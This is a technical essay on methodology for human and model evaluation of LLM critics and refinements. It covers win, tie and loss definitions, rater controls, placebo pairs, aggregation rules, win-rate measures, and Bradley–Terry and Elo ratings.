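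### When a better critique doesn't give a better answer

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* made refinement the goal of a critic's training. The method, called RCO, works as follows for each answer:

1. The critic writes four critiques.
2. The model that wrote the answer revises it five times with each critique.
3. Another model compares each revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time.
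4. The average of the ten verdicts becomes the critique's reward, again with half a point for a tie.

The critic then learns to write critiques that earn higher rewards. Each critique is judged only by its effect on an answer. The researchers contrasted this method with DPCO, in which a model compares critiques with one another and the critic learns from those preferences.

The human evaluation used 200 answers, 40 each from conversation, summarization, question answering, mathematics and programming. It compared an RCO-trained version of LLaMA-3-8B with three other critics: the same model before training, the same model trained with DPCO, and the much larger LLaMA-3-70B. LLaMA-2-7B wrote all the refinements, so that any difference between them would come from the critiques.

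Three doctoral students with a background in computing and language processing judged the critiques and the refinements separately. For critiques, they followed the instructions described earlier. For refinements, they chose the response that better followed the user's instructions and answered the question. They were told to consider each response's helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but to ignore its length. They could record a tie in either task.

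The table gives the results for the RCO-trained critic as counts out of 200 items. Net preference is the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points.

| Opposing critic | Critiques: win / tie / loss | Net preference | Refinements: win / tie / loss | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, untrained | 96 / 70 / 34 | +31.0 | 98 / 49 / 53 | +22.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B with DPCO | 76 / 65 / 59 | +8.5 | 95 / 51 / 54 | +20.5 |
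| LLaMA-3-70B | 132 / 37 / 31 | +50.5 | 86 / 67 / 47 | +19.5 |

The published percentages all convert to whole numbers of items, which suggests that the researchers combined the three students' labels into one verdict per item, though they don't explain how. A majority vote would be natural, but it would need another rule for items where each student chose a different one of the three options.

When raters judged the critiques, the critics trained with DPCO came much closer to the RCO critic than LLaMA-3-70B did. But refinements based on the DPCO critiques lost to RCO's by almost exactly the same margin as those based on LLaMA-3-70B's. The researchers concluded that a preferred critique doesn't guarantee a better refinement.

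On critiques, the net preferences for DPCO and LLaMA-3-70B are 42 points apart, with a standard error of roughly 8, so chance doesn't explain the difference. On refinements, they are only one point apart, but with 200 items the true difference could plausibly be as large as 17. The refinements are therefore better described as "comparable" than as "equally good". Raters never compared the three opposing critics with one another, so their relative standing depends entirely on how each did against RCO.

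Disagreement between raters doesn't explain the pattern either. Pairs of students agreed on about 61% of critiques and 77% of refinements, so the critique verdicts were noisier. Random noise usually pulls a net preference towards zero, so the three critics should have looked more alike on critiques, but they looked least alike there.

In GPT-4's comparisons, scores varied more across the four critics when LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model, revised the answers than when LLaMA-3-70B did. They ranged from 68.5 to 82.6 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 79.4 to 89.1 for LLaMA-3-70B. These results don't suggest that the weak reviser hid differences between critics by making the same poor use of every critique, although the check is imperfect because each model revised its own answers.

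The choice of reviser may still have favoured RCO. LLaMA-2-7B was one of the four models whose revisions produced the training rewards, so the critic could have learned what works for that model in particular. This can't be the whole explanation, because RCO also led the untrained critic and DPCO when the reviser was LLaMA-3-70B, which had played no part in training.

The most convincing reason is that a reader may value a thorough analysis, while a reviser needs instructions that it can carry out. The researchers found that DPCO's critiques were often richer but gave vaguer suggestions. In one example, the question was what a steel rocking chair is made of, and the answer said only that steel is a structural element used to make chairs. The DPCO critique correctly noted that this didn't address the question, but it also recommended "citations to academic studies". The reviser then cited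 a study in the *Journal of Materials Science* on why manufacturers choose steel for rocking chairs, which the researchers attributed to hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts.

The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method's strengths, so we can't infer from it how often such cases occur. A better test would check, item by item, how often the preferred critique led to the preferred refinement, but we can't calculate that from the published totals. Results for single tasks can't replace this test because each task has only 40 items. On question answering, for example, raters preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 17 to 9 but preferred the untrained critic's refinements by 17 to 15. This apparent reversal would disappear if two or three verdicts changed.

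Raters never compared any of these refinements with the original answers or with direct refinements. The human evaluation is therefore good evidence about which critic to choose for this reviser, but it does not show whether the reviser needed a critic.

### What raters can miss in a revision

Two critiques of an answer usually differ a lot, but an answer and its revision may be nearly, and sometimes exactly, identical. In *Self-Refine*'s mathematics task, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and the share of correct solutions rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Human raters on this task would mostly be comparing pairs with no meaningful difference. The win rate describes the whole system if researchers include unchanged answers, but only the answers the model revised if they leave them out. Both figures can be useful, but researchers should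 make clear which one they are reporting.

Blinding is also harder with revisions. Madaan and colleagues hid the source of each output, but the judges came from the team that had written example answers, feedback and improved versions for the prompts, so they knew what a refined answer was supposed to look like. The researchers describe the refined replies in conversations as more engaging and generally more elaborate, so a judge could often have guessed which reply was refined. This doesn't mean the judges favoured their own method, but independent raters would have been a better choice.

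Revisions are often longer than the originals because critiques tend to suggest additions. The original answer about the rocking chair has nine words, while both published revisions are a full paragraph. The RCO researchers told raters to ignore length, which may help a little, but raters can still see the difference, and the extra words may contain the details that make one answer better. Reporting the average length of the originals and the revisions would at least show readers how large the difference was.

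The most serious problem is a *regression*, which is a new error in a part of the answer that used to be right. Raters check whether the revision fixed the original's flaws, which they know from the critique or can quickly see. They can more easily overlook a mistake somewhere else. Madaan and colleagues analyzed a sample of conversations and found that 20% of refinements introduced a new problem.

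Raters who miss new errors could make refinement look more successful than it is. Suppose a model revises 100 answers and fixes the known flaw in every one, but adds an equally serious error to 20 of them. Raters who notice every new error would record 80 wins for the revised answers and 20 ties. Raters who notice only a quarter of the new errors would record 95 wins and 5 ties for the same revisions.

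Raters are especially likely to miss errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. When a user asked for a recipe for *koldskål*, a sweet Danish dessert, the original answer was a useless list of chopped vegetables and nuts. The DPCO critique wrongly described *koldskål* as a soup with pickled vegetables, and the reviser wrote a tidy recipe for buttermilk soup with pickled cabbage and carrots. A rater who doesn't know the dish could easily prefer this recipe because it looks much better than the original.

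Questions with known answers provide a partial check on preference scores. The RCO researchers also measured how often their models answered correctly before and after revision. With critiques from the untrained LLaMA-2-7B, the share of correct answers rose on three question-answering tests but fell slightly on three others, for example from 39.7% to 38.2% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4 compared refinements based on the same model's critiques with the original answers and gave the refinements a score of 87 out of 100. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions differ, but they suggest that a high preference score may not mean a gain in accuracy.

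When a question has no known solution, raters could mark each passage that the revision changed and check it separately. This would take longer than choosing the better answer, but it would give a count of regressions. A win rate can't provide that count, since a revision with three improvements and one new error may still win.

### Pairs with nothing to choose between

A high win rate is easier to trust if the same raters show no strong preference between answers of similar quality. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in its evaluation of short replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. The system revises the prompt that produces the replies rather than the replies themselves. The feedback for these revisions comes from language models that imitate pro-Russian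 users of the social network X.

Two raters judged 480 pairs of replies. In half the pairs, one reply came from a refined prompt and the other from the original prompt. In the other half, called *control pairs*, both replies came from refined prompts or both from original ones. Depending on the pair, the raters had to pick the reply that was more persuasive, more emotionally engaging or more likely to be shared.

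When the prompts differed, the raters chose the reply from the refined prompt 82% of the time for persuasiveness, 81% for emotional engagement and 84% for sharing. In the control pairs, their choices didn't differ significantly from an even split, so the main result is less likely to come from careless habits, such as usually choosing the text on the left.

With 160 judgements on each quality, the control can't distinguish an even split from a lean of up to about 58% to one side. More importantly, control pairs can't show what the raters were responding to in the other pairs. Before this test, Kronfeld and colleagues had added instructions to the refined prompts to avoid bad grammar, muddled metaphors and unnatural phrasing. The original prompts had no such instructions, so raters may have chosen the better-written reply whichever quality they were supposed to judge. The similar percentages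 for the three qualities would fit that explanation, but replies that really were better on all three could also produce them.

A stronger control would add the same writing instructions, a few sentences about grammar, to the original prompts. If the refined prompts still won about 80% of the time, the feedback from the imitated users would explain their advantage. A win rate close to 50% would suggest that the grammar instructions caused most of it.

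For revisions of a single answer, researchers could pair the original with a light rewording that changes no facts and fixes no flaws, as a different kind of control. If raters often preferred the rewording, part of any refinement's win rate would come from new wording alone.

### When a model's own scores rise

Many refinement systems use a model's scores to decide which version to keep, but these scores can rise without any improvement that people would notice. Kronfeld and colleagues found this in an earlier check in which two raters compared 360 pairs of replies from the refinement process. In half of the pairs, the imitated users had given one reply a much higher score than the other. The raters tended to agree with the scores on persuasiveness. They agreed with them little or not at all on emotional engagement and sharing, even when the gap in scores was large.

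The raters' comments explained part of the problem. Many replies contained grammatical errors, incoherent metaphors and misused emojis, which the simulated users had apparently not minded, so the researchers added the writing instructions. They later took the refined prompts' success with human raters as confirmation that the scores reflected real improvements. But that second test compared replies by the prompt they came from, not by their scores. It shows that the final prompts worked better than the original ones, but it doesn't show whether higher-scoring replies are usually better.

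Scores can also rise through selection alone. Suppose a system produces 25 equally good versions of a text, whose scores vary only by chance along a bell curve. The highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. A plot of the best score so far will show steady progress, although the last version is no better than the first. Kronfeld and colleagues allowed up to 25 rounds for each prompt. They averaged the scores of 18 simulated users, which reduces random error, but all 18 were versions of the same language model and could all miss the same problems.

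Self-Refine is exposed to the same problem on a smaller scale. For conversations, it excluded the first reply and kept the refined reply with the highest total score in the model's own feedback. The acronym task also gave the model a worked example of improving an acronym, in which the score rises for no good reason. The first version, CSCE, gets 2 out of 5 for being well known, with the comment that it "is not a well-known acronym". The improved version, CSCLE, gets the same comment but 5 out of 5. That change accounts for the whole rise in the total score, from 20 to 23 out of 25. The title also changes, from "Computer Science Conference and Education" to "Computer Science Conference and Learning Experience", so the new acronym doesn't meet the original request.

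## What counts as a win, a tie or a loss?

To report a figure such as Self-Refine's 75%, researchers first have to record each comparison as a win, a tie or a loss. A *tie* is an outcome that favours neither side, and how researchers define it also determines what counts as a win.

Suppose two critics review four faulty programs, and for each program a rater chooses the first critique, the second, or "tie". The rater could reasonably choose "tie" all four times. On the first program, both critiques explain the bug equally well. On the second, both explain it, but one is a few words shorter. On the third, they make different claims about a library the rater has never used. On the fourth, both praise the program and miss the bug.

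The results would then show four ties, although the critics did well on two programs and failed on another. One critique of the program with the unfamiliar library may have been much better than the other, and a rater who knew the library could have said which.

Food researchers have seen people choose "no preference" for different reasons. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 consumers two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks, with a "no preference" option. Some of the people who chose it could tell the samples apart but presumably didn't care about the difference, while others could not tell them apart.

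### Where the instruction draws the line

The wording of the question can turn a win into a tie. A rater asked which critique of the second program is *better* may pick the shorter one, but would probably say neither if asked whether either is *significantly better*, as in the short instruction in *Shepherd*. The stricter wording makes each win more meaningful, but it hides small advantages, even ones that a critic shows on almost every item.

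A recent study gave raters separate options for some of the meanings of a tie. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, studied whether hints in a question mislead language models. To check their automatic scoring, they had people compare pairs of answers with the correct answer in view. Raters could choose A, B, "Tie" if both answers were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge" if both were wrong or malformed or the rater couldn't judge the item reliably.

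Over 1,500 comparisons, raters chose "Tie" 36.5% of the time and the fourth option 8.3% of the time. A single button for both would have produced a tie rate of about 45% and hidden the fact that roughly one in five of those ties might involve two bad answers. The fourth option still combines cases where both answers are wrong, which means the models need to improve, with cases where the rater can't judge them, which may mean the study needs a different rater. Sun, Chow and colleagues also asked raters to score their confidence from 1 to 3, which could help separate these cases.

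Under their instruction, raters also had to consider correctness first, and could take length, fluency, politeness and formatting into account only if the answers were otherwise equal. This rule is sensible for checking answers, but in a comparison of critiques it could let style decide every item on which both critics found the bug. A critic could then win many comparisons without finding anything its rival missed.

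### How often raters choose a tie

Ties are too common to treat as a leftover category. *Automated Focused Feedback Generation for Scientific Writing Assistance* (Chamoun, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) compared four sets of comments on paragraphs from scientific papers. Three came from systems built on language models: GPT-4 alone; CoVe, which plans its comments first; and the researchers' own SWIF²T, which also searches the paper and other literature. The fourth came from human peer reviews.

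Eleven researchers with reviewing experience each judged ten paragraphs. Each paragraph had four comments, which make six pairs, and the raters judged each pair on three criteria, for a total of 18 comparisons per paragraph. They didn't know who had written which comment, and the order was random. The tie rate was 50.15% for reading comprehension (whether the comment showed an understanding of the paper), 31.08% for specificity and 30.63% for overall helpfulness.

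About half of the pairs tied on reading comprehension, but probably fewer than half were equally good. Human comments were short, and Chamoun and colleagues note that a brief comment gives little evidence of how well its writer understood the paper, so many of these ties may mean that the rater couldn't tell which comment was better. Two people judged the same ten paragraphs, and their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when perfect) was 0.39 with ties included and 0.78 when the researchers counted only cases in which one comment was preferred. The raters seem to have disagreed more about whether there was a difference than about which comment was better, although leaving out ties also leaves out the hardest cases.

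The reported scores also don't match the researchers' description of how they counted these ties. They say a tie gave each system half a point, so over 100 paragraphs the scores of any two systems should add up to 100. But on specificity, SWIF²T has 61.75 points against GPT-4's 22.75, a total of 84.5. On each criterion, the points missing across all pairs come to about half the number of ties, so it looks as if each tie added half a point in total instead of half a point to each side. SWIF²T's lead over GPT-4 is too large for this error to reverse, but a closer result could depend on how the researchers divided the points from ties.

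Some raters also use ties much more than others. In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues found tie rates from 0% to 25.7% among their 15 experts. Each expert made 3,060 pairwise judgements, so the highest rate amounts to nearly 800 ties. Experts who recorded more ties tended to agree less with their group's consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

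That is plausible, but an expert who is unsure of the criteria might both choose more ties and agree less with colleagues. In that case, removing the tie button would force the expert to guess without improving the judgements. The experts also worked in three groups that judged different kinds of painting, so some of the variation may come from the paintings.

### Should raters have to choose?

In a *forced choice*, the rater must choose one of the two options. Under ASTM's standard for paired preference tests (2012), people in a forced-choice test have to choose a sample even if they choose at random. If the test doesn't force a choice, the standard requires a "no preference" option and a different way of handling the data.

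The argument for forced choice is that raters can often detect a slight difference even when they are unsure, and a tie button would hide it. Suppose raters compare two critics, A and B, on 100 items. They clearly prefer A on 25 and B on 15, and are unsure about the other 60. With a tie button, the result for A is 25 wins, 60 ties and 15 losses. If raters have to choose, and A is slightly better on the 60 doubtful items so that they pick it 60% of the time, A gains 36 wins and B gains 24, for a total of 61 to 39. If there is no difference on those items, the expected total is 55 to 45.

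Forcing raters to choose adds noise. If they are only guessing, 60 guesses are like 60 coin tosses, and the number that land on A will typically differ from 30 by about four. The expected difference between a slight advantage and none is only six wins, so one study of this size could easily miss it. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on blind product tests, similarly argues that when people can't distinguish two products, their forced choices reflect chance rather than preference.

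Forced choices also make it hard to tell indifference from disagreement. A 50–50 result could mean that nobody saw a difference, or that half the raters strongly preferred a thorough critique and half a short one. A developer's choice of critic hardly matters in the first case but matters a great deal to each group of users in the second. A tie button should help distinguish these cases, as long as raters use it when they have no preference.

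### Preferences between identical samples

People often don't choose a "no preference" option, even when the two samples are the same. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 people with pairs of samples that were, as far as the researchers could ensure, identical. Most of the experiments used potato chips. When the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of consumers chose it, whether it came first, second or third on the list. The other 70% or so reported a preference.

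In an earlier test, people at home compared two cigarettes from the same production run, and 40% preferred one, 40% preferred the other and 20% had no preference. Jeon and colleagues couldn't always reproduce that split, so there seems to be no universal figure. In their test with one "no preference" option, Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did. When the researchers offered two or three "no preference" options, up to about 60% chose one of them.

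A form with separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "cannot judge" gives more information about each tie than a form with a single tie button, but it may also produce more ties, even if the critiques are the same. So researchers can't safely compare tie rates from two studies that offered different numbers of options.

Other experiments show the same tendency. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) used chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and included a pair of identical samples (a *placebo pair*) alongside the real comparisons. Most consumers reported a preference within the placebo pair. In the study by Lam and colleagues, fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference" in each of three kinds of test. Compusense (2015), the company that ran the study, reports that one kind presented a pair of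 different samples and a pair of identical ones, one after the other.

People may report such preferences because the setting contains cues, called *demand characteristics*, that suggest there is something to find. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers can use a placebo pair to identify and drop consumers who avoid the "no preference" option. But this often leaves only about 20–35% of the sample. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports keeping 80–90% by using unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the cues. This suggests that many people who "fail" a placebo pair are responding to the way the test is set up, so excluding them as careless would be a mistake.

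Placebo pairs can also show how people answer when they have no preference. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, discuss an *identicality norm*, the share of people who report a preference between identical samples of a given type of product. Suppose a placebo pair of chips gives 35% for each sample and 30% for "no preference", while two different recipes give 48% for each and 4% for "no preference". Both results are evenly split, but the recipes produce far fewer ties than the identical samples. People probably do have preferences about the recipes, with about as many favoring one as the other. Christensen and colleagues warn that the norm also contains error. They found that an earlier test comparing results with such a norm gave too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample.

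Researchers can't copy this method directly for critiques, because a rater can see that two texts are identical. They could instead pair two critiques that the same critic wrote of the same answer. One critique might be better than the other in a given pair, but over many pairs neither the first critiques nor the second should win more often. The tie rate would show roughly how many ties to expect from two equally good critics. The study of replies to pro-Russian claims used similar control pairs, but its raters had to choose a side, so those pairs couldn't produce a tie rate.

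### When scores become outcomes

Researchers can also derive outcomes from scores, as they did with the seven-point scores on CriticGPT's form. Under the simplest rule, the higher score wins and equal scores tie. A 2 against a 1 then counts the same as a 7 against a 1, even though the rater thought both critiques in the first pair were poor.

Researchers can require a *margin*, a minimum difference between the scores, before they count a win. The table shows possible results for ten invented items.

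| A's score minus B's | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If any difference in score counts as a win or a loss, A has six wins, one tie and three losses. If the difference must be at least two points, the five items with a one-point difference become ties. A then has two wins, six ties and two losses, so it no longer leads, although the rater's scores are the same.

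A one-point difference may reflect little more than a rater's passing mood, which is a reason to require a margin. But random moods should favour B about as often as A, and here four of the five one-point differences favour A. The same pattern across many more items would be good evidence that A has a small, steady advantage. Researchers should set the margin before seeing the scores, because otherwise they can choose the one that gives the result they prefer.

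When researchers infer preferences from scores, a scale with fewer points can produce more ties, much as requiring a minimum margin for a win would. Kim and colleagues compared direct choices with preferences inferred from a 9-point scale of liking and a 6-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. Both scales produced somewhat fewer false preferences between identical samples than direct choice did, and the 6-point scale produced the fewest. The researchers attribute its result to the smaller number of categories, since two similar impressions are more likely to get the same score. Broad categories can also turn a small difference into a win and a larger one into a tie. If researchers group a 7-point scale into low (1–2), medium (3–5) and high (6–7), a 6 beats a 5, but a 5 ties with a 3.

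More ties don't necessarily mean more agreement. Zhao and colleagues had five experts score paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them directly in pairs. They then converted the scores into wins, ties and losses for the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs when the outcomes came from scores, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly.

Scores can show what kind of tie occurred. On CriticGPT's form, raters score whether a critique found the known bug. Two 7s mean both critiques found it, two 1s mean both missed it, and two 4s mean the rater was unsure about both. If researchers publish only wins, ties and losses, all three cases appear as the same tie.

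Another approach is to ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons of model-written answers. Raters said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could also say that neither was valid, but they couldn't record a tie. Researchers who wanted to count only clearer preferences as wins could treat "slightly better" as a tie.

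The number of ties might also depend on who recruited the raters. One company supplied raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and their final preferences clustered near "better" on each side. Another supplied raters for questions in languages other than English, and their preferences clustered around the middle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the first company may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual questions may have been easier, which would have made the answers more alike. If training explains the difference, the same margin would count more of the second company's judgements as ties for reasons unrelated to the answers.

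### When several raters judge one item

When several people judge the same item, researchers usually need to combine their votes into one outcome. The table shows three sets of votes under four rules. To average the votes, researchers count a vote for A as +1, a tie as 0 and a vote for B as −1, then round the result to the nearest whole number.

| Rule | A, B, tie | A, tie, tie | A, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
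| Majority | no majority | tie | A wins |
| Rounded average | tie | tie | tie |
| *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* | disagreement, later a tie | A wins | disagreement, later a tie |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | tie if all preferences are slight, otherwise removed | depends on what the undecided raters choose | tie if all preferences are slight, otherwise removed |

If three raters cast one vote each for A, B and a tie, there is no majority, so researchers need a second rule, such as asking another rater or recording a tie. The average score is zero, which looks like indifference even though two of the three raters had a preference.

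In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, raters chose the more realistic of two possible questions from a judge, or voted "tie" or "both bad". If some raters voted "tie" and the rest preferred the same question, that question won, even if only one rater preferred it and two voted "tie". If raters preferred different questions, the researchers recorded a disagreement and later counted it as a tie, even if the split was two to one.

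The researchers published the disagreements separately, so readers can see how much they matter. The questions came from eight simulators and from the real justices of the US Supreme Court. The real questions had 33 ties in 152 comparisons, and one simulator based on GPT-4o had nearly the same number, 32. But 22 of the real questions' ties were disagreements, compared with only four of the simulator's. Raters often held opposite views about the real questions, while they more often judged the simulator's questions about equal to the ones they were compared with.

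*HelpSteer3-Preference* handles disagreement by discarding ratings. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. Suppose one rater prefers A, another prefers B and a third sees a tie. The third would have to pick a side because the scale has no zero. If all three chose "slightly better", the ratings might be −1, +1 and −1, which average to −0.33 and round to zero, a tie. If the first two ratings were −2 and +2, the researchers would drop the pair whatever the third rater chose.

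With five raters, this rule can turn a divided vote into a firm preference. Suppose the ratings are −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2. The three closest are −3, −2 and −2, so the final outcome is −2, or "better" for the first answer. The rule drops the ratings of the two people who preferred the second answer. The average of all five ratings would be −0.8, which rounds to only "slightly better". Removing outliers makes sense if they come from carelessness or misunderstanding, but if they reflect real differences in what people value, the published preference suggests more agreement than there was.

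The studies also differ in how they treat two bad options. Sun, Chow and colleagues counted "Both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, a single "both bad" vote marked the whole pair as bad. The pair stayed in the total but gave neither side any credit, which lowered both win rates. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed any item that at least one rater had marked as having no valid answer. If both critics miss a serious bug, the first method gives each of them half a win, the second counts it against both, and the third excludes the failure from the results.

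## How are the outcomes turned into one number?

Raters record each comparison as a win, a tie or a loss, and researchers usually reduce the three counts to one number. They can do this in several ways, which may give very different results from the same data.

In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) trained a model to mark the location, type and severity of each error in a translation. Google's language model PaLM 2 then used these marks to revise its own translations. Professional bilingual raters compared the revised English-to-German translations with the originals, with one rater for each pair. Raters preferred the revised version in 38% of comparisons and the original in 16%, and the other 46% were ties.

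In the formulas below, *W*, *T* and *L* are the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and *N* is their sum.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Revised translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict win rate | *W* ÷ *N* | How often do raters prefer this side? | 38% |
| Half-tie win rate | (*W* + *T*/2) ÷ *N* | How often would this side win if a coin toss settled every tie? | 61% |
| Decided win rate | *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*) | When raters have a preference, how often is it for this side? | 70% |
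| Net preference | (*W* − *L*) ÷ *N* | How much more often does this side win than lose? | 22 percentage points |
| Win–loss ratio | *W* ÷ *L* | How many wins are there for each loss? | about 2.4 |

Xu and colleagues report a ratio of 2.34, while 38 ÷ 16 is 2.375. Rounding probably explains the difference, since percentages that round to 38 and 16 can have a ratio from about 2.27 to 2.48.

With 46% ties, two equally good versions would each win 27% of the time, so a strict win rate of 38% is above break-even despite being under 50%. The break-even point is 50% for the half-tie and decided win rates, zero for net preference, and 1 for the win–loss ratio.

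Some of these measures are equivalent. The half-tie win rate is always 50% plus half the net preference, here 50 + 11, so the two always rank systems in the same order. The decided win rate and the win–loss ratio can also be computed from each other, because 2.375 wins for each loss means 2.375 wins in every 3.375 decided pairs. Choosing a measure is therefore a choice about how to count ties. A strict win rate treats a tie like a loss, the half-tie rate and net preference put it midway between a win and a loss, and the decided rate and the ratio leave it out.

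### When the measures disagree

Suppose two critics, A and B, each face the same baseline critic on 100 items. Critic A wins 30, ties 60 and loses 10. Critic B wins 45, ties 25 and loses 30.

| Measure | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict win rate | 30% | 45% |
| Half-tie win rate | 60% | 57.5% |
| Decided win rate | 75% | 60% |
| Net preference | +20 | +15 |
| Win–loss ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 |

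B leads only on the strict win rate, which counts losses the same as ties. B has 15 more wins than A but also 20 more losses.

The decided win rate can mislead in the opposite way. A third critic with 8 wins, 90 ties and 2 losses would have a decided win rate of 80%, the highest of the three. But its net preference would be only 6 points, because on nine items in ten it made no difference which critique the reader received.

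Xu and colleagues also compared their method with simpler kinds of feedback, and in two of those comparisons it had the same strict win rate of 33%. It lost 19% of the time to a reviser that was given only whether an automatic quality score had fallen below a threshold, and 27% of the time to one that was given a numerical score from the error-marking model. The net preferences are therefore 14 and 6 points, a difference that the strict win rates don't show.

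The number of ties also depends on which items researchers include. Raters saw only the 465 of 2,037 translations in which the error-marking model had found a mistake. PaLM 2 left the other 1,572 unchanged, so each would have been an automatic tie with the original. If the researchers had included them, the strict win rate would have fallen from 38% to about 9%, the half-tie rate from 61% to about 52.5%, and net preference from 22 points to 5. The decided win rate would have stayed at 70%.

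Tie rates can vary even more between languages and criteria. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models that judge answers, includes human comparisons in seven languages. On naturalness, raters recorded ties for 95.1% of the French pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. No system could therefore have a strict win rate above 4.9% on the French pairs. The decided win rate would avoid this limit, but in French it would be based on fewer than 5% of the pairs.

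Medical researchers have also argued about whether to leave out ties. In some trials, they pair each treated patient with each untreated one and record which did better. They call the ratio of wins to losses the *win ratio*, and the version that adds half the ties to each side the *win odds*, as *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* explains. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* gives the example of a heart-valve trial with 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio is 1.48 but the win odds are 1.28, and the article concludes that leaving out ties exaggerates the benefit of treatment.

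That criticism goes a little too far, because 1.48 is correct for the pairs in which one patient did better and misleads only when applied to all pairs. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* recommends publishing the difference between wins and losses beside the ratio. In one heart-failure trial with 75.6% ties, that difference was only 1.9 percentage points. This advice also suits comparisons of critiques, but publishing the three counts is even better, because readers can use them to calculate every measure in the table.

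### One strength for each critic

Two critics need only one comparison rate, but four critics form six pairs and ten form 45. The *Bradley–Terry model* summarises all these rates by giving each critic a single number, its strength. If critic A has strength *a* and critic B has strength *b*, then

chance that A beats B = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a critic with twice its rival's strength should win two comparisons in three. The mathematician Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

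Researchers can use strengths to predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A is four times as strong as C and should beat it 80% of the time. Real preferences are rarely this consistent, so researchers choose the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, describe a simple way to do this. They used it on 2,696 human judgements of videos made by six models. The steps, put in terms of critics, are:

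1. Give every critic a strength of 1.
2. For each opponent a critic has faced, divide their number of comparisons by the sum of their two strengths, and add up the results.
3. Divide the critic's total wins by that sum to get its new strength.
4. Repeat for all critics until the strengths stop changing, then rescale them so that their geometric mean is 1.

Suppose raters compare each pair of critics A, B and C 100 times, without ties. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C 70 times each, so A has 140 wins, B has 100 and C has 60. After the first round of calculation, A's strength is 140 ÷ (100/2 + 100/2), or 1.4, while B's is 1.0 and C's is 0.6. After more rounds, the strengths settle at about 1.78, 1.00 and 0.56.

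These strengths imply that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and A beats C 76%. The totals match the observed wins, with A getting 64 + 76 = 140, but the observed rate for each pair was 70%. The Bradley–Terry model has to place A further from C than from B, although raters preferred A to both equally often. Anyone choosing between A and C should look at their direct comparison as well as their strengths.

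### The Elo scale

Researchers often convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A rating difference of *d* points in A's favour means that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

and the difference follows from the strengths:

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*a* ÷ *b*)

In the example, A's rating is about 1600, B's is 1500 and C's is 1400. The midpoint of 1500 is a convention. As *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) points out, only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a critic rated 1600 in one study may be worse than a critic rated 1500 in another.

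McAleese and colleagues used this scale to summarise the comparisons between CriticGPT, ChatGPT and human critics. They counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, then used a standard optimisation program to fit all the ratings to the comparisons at once.

Inbasekar and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*. Researchers using this method draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, with replacement, so some entries appear several times and others not at all. They then refit the ratings, and repeat the process many times to see how much the ratings vary. Inbasekar and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and used the middle 95% of the resulting ratings as their interval. They resampled whole prompts to keep all the comparisons on one prompt together. Comparisons of critiques should be grouped in a similar way, because the six comparisons from one of CriticGPT's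 forms share a program and a rater and so are not independent.

CriticGPT's win rate of 62.8% against human critics on natural bugs corresponds to

400 × log₁₀(62.8 ÷ 37.2) ≈ 91 points

if that rate counts ties as halves. The 60.4% for people who worked with CriticGPT's help corresponds to about 73 points. A gap of 18 points sounds more impressive than one of 2.4 percentage points, but it is the same difference. Elo points also grow faster than win rates towards the end of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while a rise from 80% to 90% adds about 141, and a critic that wins every comparison has no finite rating at all.

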